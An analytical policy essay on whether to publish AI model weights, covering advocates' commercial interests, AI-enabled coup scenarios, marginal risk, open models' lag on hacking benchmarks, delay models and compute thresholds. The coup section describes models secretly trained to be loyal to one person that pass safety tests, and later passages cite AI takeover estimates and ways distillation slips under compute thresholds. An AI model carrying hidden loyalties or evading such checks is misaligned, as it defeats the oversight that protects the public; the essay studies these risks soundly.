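Most of these people would gain from the policies they recommend. Nvidia sells the processors on which people run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers for the same purpose. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which helps businesses build their own AI systems, and the search company Perplexity, though his post mentions neither. Both companies are listed as signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the July letter. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which offers free courses and software. Five months after his essay, he helped found Answer.AI, a company that turns AI research into products. Barak's position less obviously benefits his employer, OpenAI, which earns most of its money from models it keeps closed. He writes that a conversation with its chief executive, Sam Altman, prompted his post, but that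 the views are his own.

The July letter began with 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. Anthropic sells hosted models and would lose customers if free ones were as good. It also wants the government to stop rivals from distilling its models on an industrial scale, which would protect its business as well as its safeguards. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg slams OpenAI- Anthropic over 'centralisation' of AI power* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have faced scrutiny for lobbying against Chinese open models.

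Meta's approach has changed with its commercial position. According to Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, the company spent about a year focusing on proprietary models it could charge for. On 10 August 2026, the day it published Zuckerberg's essay, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* describes Glimmer as a laptop-capable model with 30 billion weights, distilled from Meta's larger Muse Spark 1.2. Meta promised to release weights for Spark later.

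Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* lists the essay's policy requests that would help Meta, including faster data centre construction, fewer restrictions on training data and legal protection for distillation. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest has taken over the debate "from all sides". These interests are a good reason to check each side's reasoning, but they do not show that it is wrong.

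### How concentrated AI could end a democracy

Coups have usually needed many willing participants. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with machines no longer needs their consent. They describe three ways in which a small group, or even one person, might take over an established democracy:

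- A head of government or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone at an AI company secretly trains models to be loyal to them. The models pass their safety tests, and the armed forces later install them in weapons.
- A few officials or executives have exclusive access to superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to build up power until they can seize control.

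Publishing weights would help most against exclusive access, since the plotters' advantage would shrink if their opponents had a similar model. It might also help researchers look for secret loyalties, although a developer could publish a model without them and supply the army with a different one. It would do little about an army of obedient machines, because citizens with the same model would still lack soldiers and robots.

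Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their strongest systems with several institutions, let auditors check them for hidden loyalties, and enforce rules against using AI to seize power. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures don't require giving the weights to the public, but they imply that secrecy inside a company or an army is dangerous even when the public has no access.

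Laws meant to prevent misuse could make tyranny more likely. Governments can track uranium without interfering much with ordinary life, because it has few uses and nobody has to monitor the people who use the electricity it generates. Processors have many ordinary uses, so a government trying to stop every dangerous one might have to watch what people do on their computers. Howard quotes Yonadav Shavit, who designed a scheme for verifying how AI chips are used, as saying that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing people's personal machines, which Shavit considers unacceptable. A government could later use this surveillance against its opponents, much as an official could misuse Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon.

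A dictatorship with AI police and soldiers might also be very hard to overthrow, so it could last much longer than the damage from most attacks. Suppose a restriction cut the annual chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.3% to 0.1% but raised the annual chance of a lasting dictatorship from 0.1% to 0.4%. The combined risk would rise from about 0.4% to 0.5%. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the restriction would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, but the added danger of dictatorship depends on how much power the restriction creates. Permanent surveillance of every processor creates a great deal of power, far more than a rule against publishing the weights of a few models that fail a biological safety test.

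### Contests in which equal tools cancel out

Zuckerberg told Axios that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. In his August essay, published by Meta, he argues that people's interests differ too much for any single superintelligence to be benevolent to everyone. He would therefore give everyone a superintelligent agent that pursues its owner's goals, and rely on people and institutions to check one another. He gives three examples in which one party's monopoly is harmful and equal access is not: lawyers, a person with superhuman hacking skills, and a business that outcompetes all its rivals.

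Economists often model such contests by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort or skill. If two lawyers have 60 and 40 units of skill, the better one wins 60% of the time. If AI makes both ten times as good, they have 600 and 400 units, and the odds do not change. If AI does nearly all the work, the two sides become almost equal and the merits of the case matter more, which is the improvement Zuckerberg hopes for. In both cases, giving AI to both sides does not help the party in the wrong.

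Making a weapon is different, because it takes a certain amount of skill regardless of how skilled anyone else is. Suppose producing a pathogen takes 40 units of skill and a malicious novice has 5. A model that makes everyone ten times as skilled gives the novice 50, which is enough. Vaccine designers also become ten times as skilled, but that does not stop the novice from producing the pathogen, and new vaccines still need trials and factories.

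Software lies between these cases, since defenders can sometimes remove a flaw before anyone exploits it. Zuckerberg's business example fits his argument best. A company with a monopoly on superintelligence could charge what it liked and drive other firms out of business, and competitors with similar models could prevent that. He has good reasons to fear an economic monopoly, but we can infer little from them about whether wide access would prevent a pandemic.

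### Waiting for harmful examples

Against biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg relies on controlling materials and approving treatments faster rather than on a balance of power. He would "adjust" if harmful examples appeared. He thinks it is reasonable to be cautious about restrictions because people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because it offers no financial reward.

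Learning from mistakes works well when the early ones are small and people can undo the decision that led to them. Suppose people occasionally misuse a model in biology, and 20 incidents are minor for every catastrophic one. The first incident then has a 95% chance of being minor. A company that hosts the model can respond to that warning by withdrawing it or blocking the dangerous requests, but if the weights are public, copies remain in use. If ten more incidents follow, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is 1 − (20/21)^10, or about 39%.

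A government could still respond to the warning by tightening controls on materials, and developers could stop publishing stronger models. These measures might lower the remaining risk, but they take time, and anyone who already has the model can keep using it in the meantime. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic.

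Zuckerberg's other proposals would also make warnings easier to miss, because neither public weights nor his private mode for hosted agents would let a provider see what users ask. A failed attempt to make a weapon would probably come to light only if a supplier, a neighbour or the police noticed something. He could reasonably reply that earlier warnings don't justify spying on everyone's conversations, but then he couldn't rely on those warnings to tell him when to change course.

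Zuckerberg says Meta's independent directors will approve safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. He also recommends giving governments early versions of models so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. Both steps come before release, when deciding not to publish a model causes at most a delay. Their value depends on how strict the criteria are and on how independent the directors are from Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can therefore replace the directors.

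His proposal to control materials is sensible, and Howard made a similar one in 2023. Howard argued that securing laboratory equipment would be a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers, and that any AI able to exploit a piece of equipment could also help identify it as a danger. But identifying a weakness is often easier than fixing it, as the backlog of unpatched software flaws shows. If the safety of publishing a capable biology model depends on controls on materials, governments need those controls working before the weights are public.

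### Public weights and unequal computing power

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same model, but those with more computing power can do more with it. A company with 100,000 top-end processors could run 12,500 copies of a model that needs eight of them, while most households could not run one. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars and notes that even universities can hardly get the computing power for such work. Barak also acknowledges that AI systems are getting larger and more expensive, unlike the personal computers that once moved computing out of big institutions.

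Zuckerberg uses this inequality to reassure people about terrorists, since the police and armed forces, with more computing power, would get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". But if unequal computing power lets the police overwhelm criminals who have the same model, it also lets a tyrant's police overwhelm dissidents. And it offers little protection against a terrorist, who only needs enough help to complete one attack.

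Zuckerberg suggests that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electrical power. In that case, a system using just over 1% of the world's computing power would outmatch everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta, other leading developers and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to keep up, and promise to devote most of it to people's own goals. The balance of power would then depend on a few very large companies keeping that promise.

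Mark Zuckerberg would offer free agents to billions of people and auction extra computing power, which may be efficient but favours whoever can pay most. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long supported decentralisation, calls this "home ownership in a company town", according to Shimabukuro (2026). Goertzel argues that balancing power among users of Meta's system does not give them power over the system. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote a similar objection from Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future. Lane supports open-source AI but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

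Open weights might even lead to greater state control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's director of strategic futures, warns in a passage quoted by BuzzMachine's *AI Communism* that if open models dominate, the state may end up providing AI as a public good. This could happen if free copies left private companies unable to recover the cost of training, because someone would still have to pay for new models. Ball's employer has a commercial interest in this argument, since it would lose sales to free models. The outcome is also far from certain, because a state could fund models without controlling how people use them.

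People with their own copies of a model gain some independence, because they can leave a host that raises its prices, censors an answer or secretly worsens its service. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns that without this choice people will depend on digital services that they cannot "inspect, adapt, or control". A model can provide much of this independence without being the best available or having detailed knowledge of pathogens. Citizens might use such a model to examine a government budget, challenge a decision in court or organise a protest.

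### How many rivals are enough?

Howard's fear of an all-powerful licensing board confuses the power to license AI with possession of it. The US Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines companies may sell, but it does not own the medicines, and courts can overturn its decisions. A board that could only forbid the publication of certain weights would have even less power over AI than one that licensed all development, because companies could still build and host competing models. Howard is right that large companies may capture a regulator and use it to keep out newcomers. That is a reason to limit the regulator's powers and let courts review its decisions, but it does not show that every restriction creates a monopoly.

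Competition among closed developers would provide some of the restraint Zuckerberg wants, and he agrees that leading companies whose models have different values could check one another. But a government can pressure a few companies much more easily than millions of people with their own copies. Companies may also share interests that conflict with the public's. Universities, courts, legislatures, opposition parties and preferably some organisations abroad would therefore also need access to strong models.

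Each additional organisation with a comparable model adds less protection against an abuse of power, while the risk of misuse keeps growing with the number of users. Suppose each organisation has an independent 50% chance of being willing and able to resist an abuse. With ten of them, the chance that none can is about 0.1%, so adding another hundred million would barely reduce it. But if each user has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the annual risk is about one in a million with a thousand users and about 10% with a hundred million. Real organisations are not independent, since one government may threaten them all, so a country might need hundreds of varied institutions rather than ten, but it would still need far fewer than its whole population.

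Institutions also restrain one another in ways that do not work on a lone attacker. Companies fear losing customers and lawsuits, and governments fear losing elections and wars. Someone who secretly prepares a pathogen and does not care about surviving has no such losses to fear. The checks and balances that Barak admires divide authority among Congress, the president and the courts, and have never required giving every citizen the powers of all three.

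However, somebody has to decide which institutions get access, and a president planning to stay in power illegally would exclude the opposition. A law could name the institutions in advance and let courts enforce their access, but a legislature under the president's control could repeal it, and the company providing the model could cut them off in an emergency. Public weights avoid this problem because anyone can hold them without approval. If institutions kept their own copies of the weights under strong security, nobody could cut them off remotely, although each additional copy would give thieves another target.

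## Whom a restriction delays

Withholding a model's weights makes little difference to someone who can get a similar model elsewhere. Sophisticated adversaries often can, while most small actors have to wait until a developer publishes one. How much safety a restriction provides therefore depends on who has to wait and what they would have done with the model in the meantime.

### Marginal risk

Early warnings about open weights often relied on examples of a model giving dangerous instructions, and supporters replied that the same information was already on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that reply into a general test. They proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds beyond what substitutes already make possible. A substitute is another model or tool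 adequate for the same task, such as a search engine or a hosted model. An analyst first estimates how much harm people could do without the open model and how well existing defences work, then looks for evidence of what the release would add. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found the research insufficient to show how large the marginal risk was.

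Marginal risk became the standard test largely because a restriction can prevent only the risk a model adds. If a criminal already has an equally good model, withholding another one protects nobody from that criminal. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, relied on marginal risk in July 2024 when it advised against restricting open weights for the time being. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published gpt-oss in 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with open models already available for download. They concluded that the fine-tuned version might be slightly more capable in biology but did not advance the state of the art by much.

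Bengio and colleagues object in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk add up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.1% and each new model raises it by a tenth of its current level. Every developer can truthfully say its own release adds little, but after ten releases the chance is 0.26%, and after 24 it is almost 1%.

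Despite the objection, the test still holds for a single developer that cannot influence its rivals. If someone else will publish an equally dangerous model next week, holding back delays the danger by a week. But a government that can set a rule for many developers should compare what happens if they all publish with what happens if none do. The difference may be large even if each release looks harmless on its own.

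Harm is also hard to trace to a particular release once many models are in use. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", a run of critical software flaws, as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. People using many different models have contributed to the surge in discovered flaws, so an analyst who examined one release at a time could easily have judged each release acceptable.

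### How soon open substitutes appear

Raschka estimates that open models trail the best publicly available closed models by about three months. According to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he scores every model on one fixed version of a general benchmark index, because later versions use different tests. He then finds when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as each open one. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, when the lag had reached 93 days. Other open models were 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind when they were released.

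The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports an October estimate by the research group Epoch AI that puts the lag at 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimates about four months for the same model.

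Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and published the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it was almost seven months behind. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also warns that the figures do not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

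The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Models may have seen the public questions during training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests by the security company Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so this finding does not show that the true lag is longer, but it does make scores a poor guide to how a model handles unfamiliar software.

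An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the task. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Someone who can try repeatedly would hardly notice that difference. The gap is much wider for longer operations. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different set of tests. GLM-5.3 may therefore be an adequate substitute for the stronger models when a criminal wants to exploit one flaw, but a poor one for taking over a company's network.

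People who insist on using their own machines have to wait longer than these figures suggest. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the leading model on a general index, and the best one that fits on a single processor scored about 23 points below. Someone willing to rent computers can avoid most of that disadvantage. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, compared with $85 for the closed models it used as a benchmark. A small actor could easily afford any of these amounts.

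An open substitute may also have very weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking tests. A person misusing GLM-5.2 for tasks like these would not need to find a copy with the refusals removed.

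CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked some sensitive biology questions, but fewer than those of American models. It also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open models. GLM-5.2's successor refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, although Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company used the delay to strengthen its controls and gave selected security partners early access.

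### Who gains most from an immediate release

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these delays mathematically, dividing the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders include many independent organisations and the people who maintain software.

Suppose a developer withholds a model, and a group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The group then waits an average of 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release would have given the group the model from the start, so release adds q·e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the model is to that group. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates and sets q to 1.

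| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait | Added after 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | About 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

After a year, releasing the model helps sophisticated adversaries less than it helps defenders, because more adversaries than defenders would have found another model by then. Restricting the model would have given those adversaries an average head start of about four and a half months over defenders. This is the best argument against relying on restrictions to stop hostile states.

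The result depends on how fast each side finds substitutes and how useful the model is to each. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 0.82 to adversaries' capability after a year and 0.22 to defenders'. Adversaries can also gain more despite finding substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful for attack. In one of Commey's examples, they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so release adds 0.68 to their capability and 0.61 to defenders'. Biology may be closer to this example than software is, because its defences take longer to build.

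Opportunists gain the most in the table because they have no other route to the capability. Suppose that, with full use of the model, defenders would prevent $10 billion of harm a year and sophisticated adversaries would cause $10 billion. At the one-year mark, release adds $5.0 billion a year of protection and $3.9 billion of harm, a net benefit of $1.1 billion before counting opportunists. Release does more harm than good if opportunists would cause more than $1.1 billion of harm a year, about a ninth of what the sophisticated adversaries would cause with full use.

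The case for restriction is therefore strongest for small actors. But Commey's assumption that opportunists have almost no substitutes holds only if other developers also withhold comparable models. If a comparable open model appears after six months on average, roughly the lag Epoch AI found in cybersecurity, the rate at which opportunists gain substitutes is 2 per year rather than 0. After a year, the original release would then have added only 0.14 to their capability. A single company that withholds its model delays small actors by months, while a rule covering every comparable model could delay them for as long as it lasts.

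A rival's release also reaches everyone on the same day, whereas Commey treats each group's search as independent. He acknowledges that his analysis leaves out such common shocks. After a release, groups differ only in how quickly they can put the released model to use.

A six-month delay may still be worthwhile. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before people can get similar abilities without the safeguards. If publishing a model would add 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe, a six-month delay avoids about 0.1 percentage points of risk, even if nobody uses the time to prepare.

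### When release becomes better than control

Commey also examines how the best policy depends on how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. The faster they do, the less a restriction achieves against them, so the case for broad release grows steadily. If control would be better when adversaries can never find a substitute, and release would be better when they find one immediately, the two are equally good at exactly one rate in between, with control better at slower rates and release better at faster ones.

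Suppose that if adversaries could never find a substitute for the model, releasing it would be worse than controlling it by 70% of all the harm they could do with it. At Commey's discount rate, release becomes better if they would find a substitute in less than about 15 months on average. If more misuse by opportunists raised the 70% to 90%, the average wait would have to be less than four months. If it reached 100%, control would be better however quickly adversaries found substitutes. If the benefits of release are large enough, release is always better.

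In the extreme case, a state already has an adequate model, so withholding another leaves its capability unchanged and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that control is then justified only if it prevents enough misuse by others and enough lasting losses to outweigh what defenders lose. Someone who defends a restriction by pointing to China, for example, needs to explain which Chinese organisations lack a comparable model.

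Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the permanent harm from being unable to recall the weights. For each combination, he calculated which policy did the most good overall.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards | 43.6% |
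| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders early access, then publishes the weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Hosts the model or limits it to approved users | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares are how often each policy wins within ranges that Commey chose to illustrate his argument rather than estimated from data, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access won in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3%, almost as often as safeguarded open weights, when he widened them. A critic could get a different winner by choosing different ranges.

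Within the ranges tested, the case for controlled access depends more on how much harm small actors would do than on how quickly hostile states can find another model. Controlled access came out ahead in only 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. For the speed at which adversaries find substitutes, its share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest.

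Safeguarded open weights do well partly because Commey assumes that safeguards prevent between 30% and 85% of opportunistic misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them. This assumption is plausible if many casual users give up when a model refuses, but it does not fit GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's tasks. For misuse of that kind, its release was closer to the minimally restricted policy, which won least often.

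Commey's ranges also suit hacking and fraud better than pandemics. In his main set of combinations, the permanent loss from safeguarded release is at most 0.65 units, while ordinary misuse can cause losses of up to 1.4 units a year. Users of his model have to supply their own figure for the loss from a catastrophe. Someone who thinks open weights carry even a small chance of a pandemic that kills millions might set the permanent loss far higher, and would then find controlled access best much more often.

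His results for the defender-first window depend on whether defenders can put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute model and before the weights become public. With his illustrative rates, selected defenders take about five months on average to put protections in place. A two-week window like the one Z.ai used would have about a 9% chance of giving them a real head start. A window of almost two years would have a 72% chance, and lengthening it further would barely help, because in most of the remaining cases adversaries would already have found a substitute.

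### Greenblatt's comparison of two dangers

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts a figure on catastrophic misuse, which Commey leaves to the user. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote it after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. He compares a world in which developers publish the weights of models with that ability to one in which nobody does and hosted models have good safeguards. This avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with each release.

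Greenblatt estimates that open weights at this level would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open weights would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires either an increase of about 0.3 points or some chance of much deadlier attacks. He adds that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do. He calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One commenter replied that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive methods already open to them, and another thought 0.1 points was too low.

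At $1 million to $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually. Greenblatt doubts that publishing a model's weights adds that much economic benefit over hosted access to the same model. He would therefore consider publishing the weights harmful if nothing else were at stake.

He still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because he worries more about AI systems taking control from humans. He puts the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across the possible outcomes. Open weights let researchers outside AI companies examine and modify powerful models, which could help them learn to prevent a takeover. They also make more people aware of what AI can do, which might reduce other dangers too, such as a coup carried out with AI.

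Even a very small benefit of this kind could outweigh the deaths from misuse. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the expected loss from 20% to 19.99% would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, while five years of misuse at Greenblatt's rate would cause 500,000. But if open weights raised the expected loss by the same amount, the extra deaths would add to those from misuse. Greenblatt accepts that open weights might speed up the development of more dangerous AI by helping outside researchers make models more capable. Nobody can measure effects this small, so his conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open weights help safety research more than they speed up AI.

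Commenters questioned the benefit to research. One found little sign that safety researchers used the full versions of DeepSeek's large open models, and noted that they mostly used much smaller ones. If that is typical, developers could publish small models that are less useful to a bioterrorist and still provide most of the research benefit. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use models with 70 billion weights and will probably use larger ones, but agreed that the benefit is uncertain. He also said the benefit would be substantially smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models. That would require trusted access for a limited number of researchers, and would not give small actors the weights.

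Greenblatt does not campaign for publishing these models, which he says would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He would consider it unilateral and aggressive for a company to publish one, unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. But he thinks people who mainly fear an AI takeover should not campaign against publication at this level of capability. Some of them want to oppose early releases to set a precedent for more dangerous models, and he doubts the precedent would be worth the political fight.

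Greenblatt's case for tolerating open-weight releases applies only to a limited range of capability. He expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up AI research by about half or can survive and copy themselves without human help, and probably also once they can greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons. Anthropic's best models are no longer clearly below its CB-2 threshold, which covers a similar biological weapons ability. If open models follow a few months behind, Greenblatt's reasons may soon stop applying to the strongest of them.

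## Licensing, mandatory testing and limits on computing power

A company that withholds a model delays small actors only until someone else publishes a comparable one. People who want a longer delay therefore seek rules that bind every developer. They have proposed licences, compulsory tests, thresholds for training computation, identity checks on people who rent processors, export controls on chips, and bans on particular models. As of December 2026, neither American nor European law requires developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. China screens models before developers may offer them to the public, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, but the screening enforces the government's controls on information.

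### Licences and compulsory tests

Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need an agency's approval before training or publishing a sufficiently capable model, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. A licence needed only for publishing weights would give the agency much less power than the board Howard feared, but would still cover the step that matters most for small actors. Some officials in the Trump administration compared an early plan to an "FDA for AI" (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*), but the order the president signed in June 2026 does not authorise compulsory licences.

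Compulsory testing is a milder proposal. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei proposes that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Supporters disagree about who should run the tests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggests an industry body supervised by the government, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. A bill called the Great American AI Act would instead have CAISI, the government's testing centre, oversee a network of vetted auditors.

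Testing prevents misuse only if failing the test has consequences. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls for testing both open and closed models, and accepts that the reviews would need a ban on models that fail. MacCarthy answers the objection that testing an open model is pointless, because users can strip out its safeguards within minutes, by replying that people can remove closed models' safeguards too. This is true, but it does not show that the test would be informative. A better reply is to test the model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss, because the result then depends on the capabilities a malicious user would get.

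Every developer could face the same test, with a pass mark that depends on how the model is released. A hosted model with dangerous knowledge might pass because its provider filters requests and watches for abuse, while the same model might fail as a download. Passing a dangerous model by mistake is also more serious when its weights are open, because nobody can recall them. Suppose testers have a 95% chance of catching each dangerous model, and they test 20 of them over several years. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

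Licensing and mandatory testing do not affect models that people have already downloaded. A small actor could also wait for a developer outside the scheme to release a comparable model, or try to use prompts to get around an approved hosted model's refusals.

### Training computation as a trigger

Regulators must decide which models to examine before they know how dangerous each one is. Many laws base this decision on training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More computation generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Regulators can also check it against the developer's hardware and electricity use.

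The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Two of the six calculate the model's prediction and four adjust the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens, the total is:

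6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This model is over the threshold. If its developer had stopped at 15 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, in which case only those count.)

A top-end processor might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 processors would train the larger version in about five weeks, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $17 million. A powerful gaming computer with a quarter of the speed of one of these processors would need almost 4,000 years. A threshold of 10^25 operations therefore exempts hobbyists and most universities, and it covers few enough developers for an agency to identify each one.

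Better training methods weaken the threshold. If they halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years someone could train an equally capable model with 1.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of the threshold. The Act tells the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect improved algorithms and hardware, but it isn't obvious which way the figure should move. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold should arguably rise as those models improve. But a small actor needs only a model good enough for one attack, however far it lags behind the most advanced ones, and the threshold would have to fall to keep covering such a model.

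Distillation weakens the compute threshold further. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens generated by the 100-billion-weight model. The training takes 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Generating the tokens takes another 4 × 10^23, because running a model requires only about two operations per weight for each token. The total is less than a fifteenth of the threshold. The smaller model probably won't match the larger one at everything, but it may come close on the tasks its developer chose.

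People can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more computation when they use it, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. At GLM-5.3's 12% success rate in exploiting software flaws, ten independent attempts would produce at least one working attack 72% of the time, with no extra training computation. Repeated attempts help most where a computer can check each one, as it can with hacking, and less with biological protocols, which someone has to test in a laboratory.

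A model trained on specialised data may be dangerous at a much smaller scale. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The Act partly remedies this by also letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The criteria, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of weights, the quality or size of the training data, and the model's types of input and output. But the Commission has to notice the model first, and the developer may have published the weights by then. A compute threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which developers to test than for deciding which models are safe.

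### Why limits on training are easier to enforce than limits on use

Training a leading model requires thousands of processors working together for weeks. The processors need an industrial power supply, and very few companies make them. Using the model takes far less computation. At two operations per weight for each token, the 100-billion-weight model needs 2 × 10^14 operations to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens, which would take one processor in the example about half a second. Training the model took as much computation as producing 60 billion such answers.

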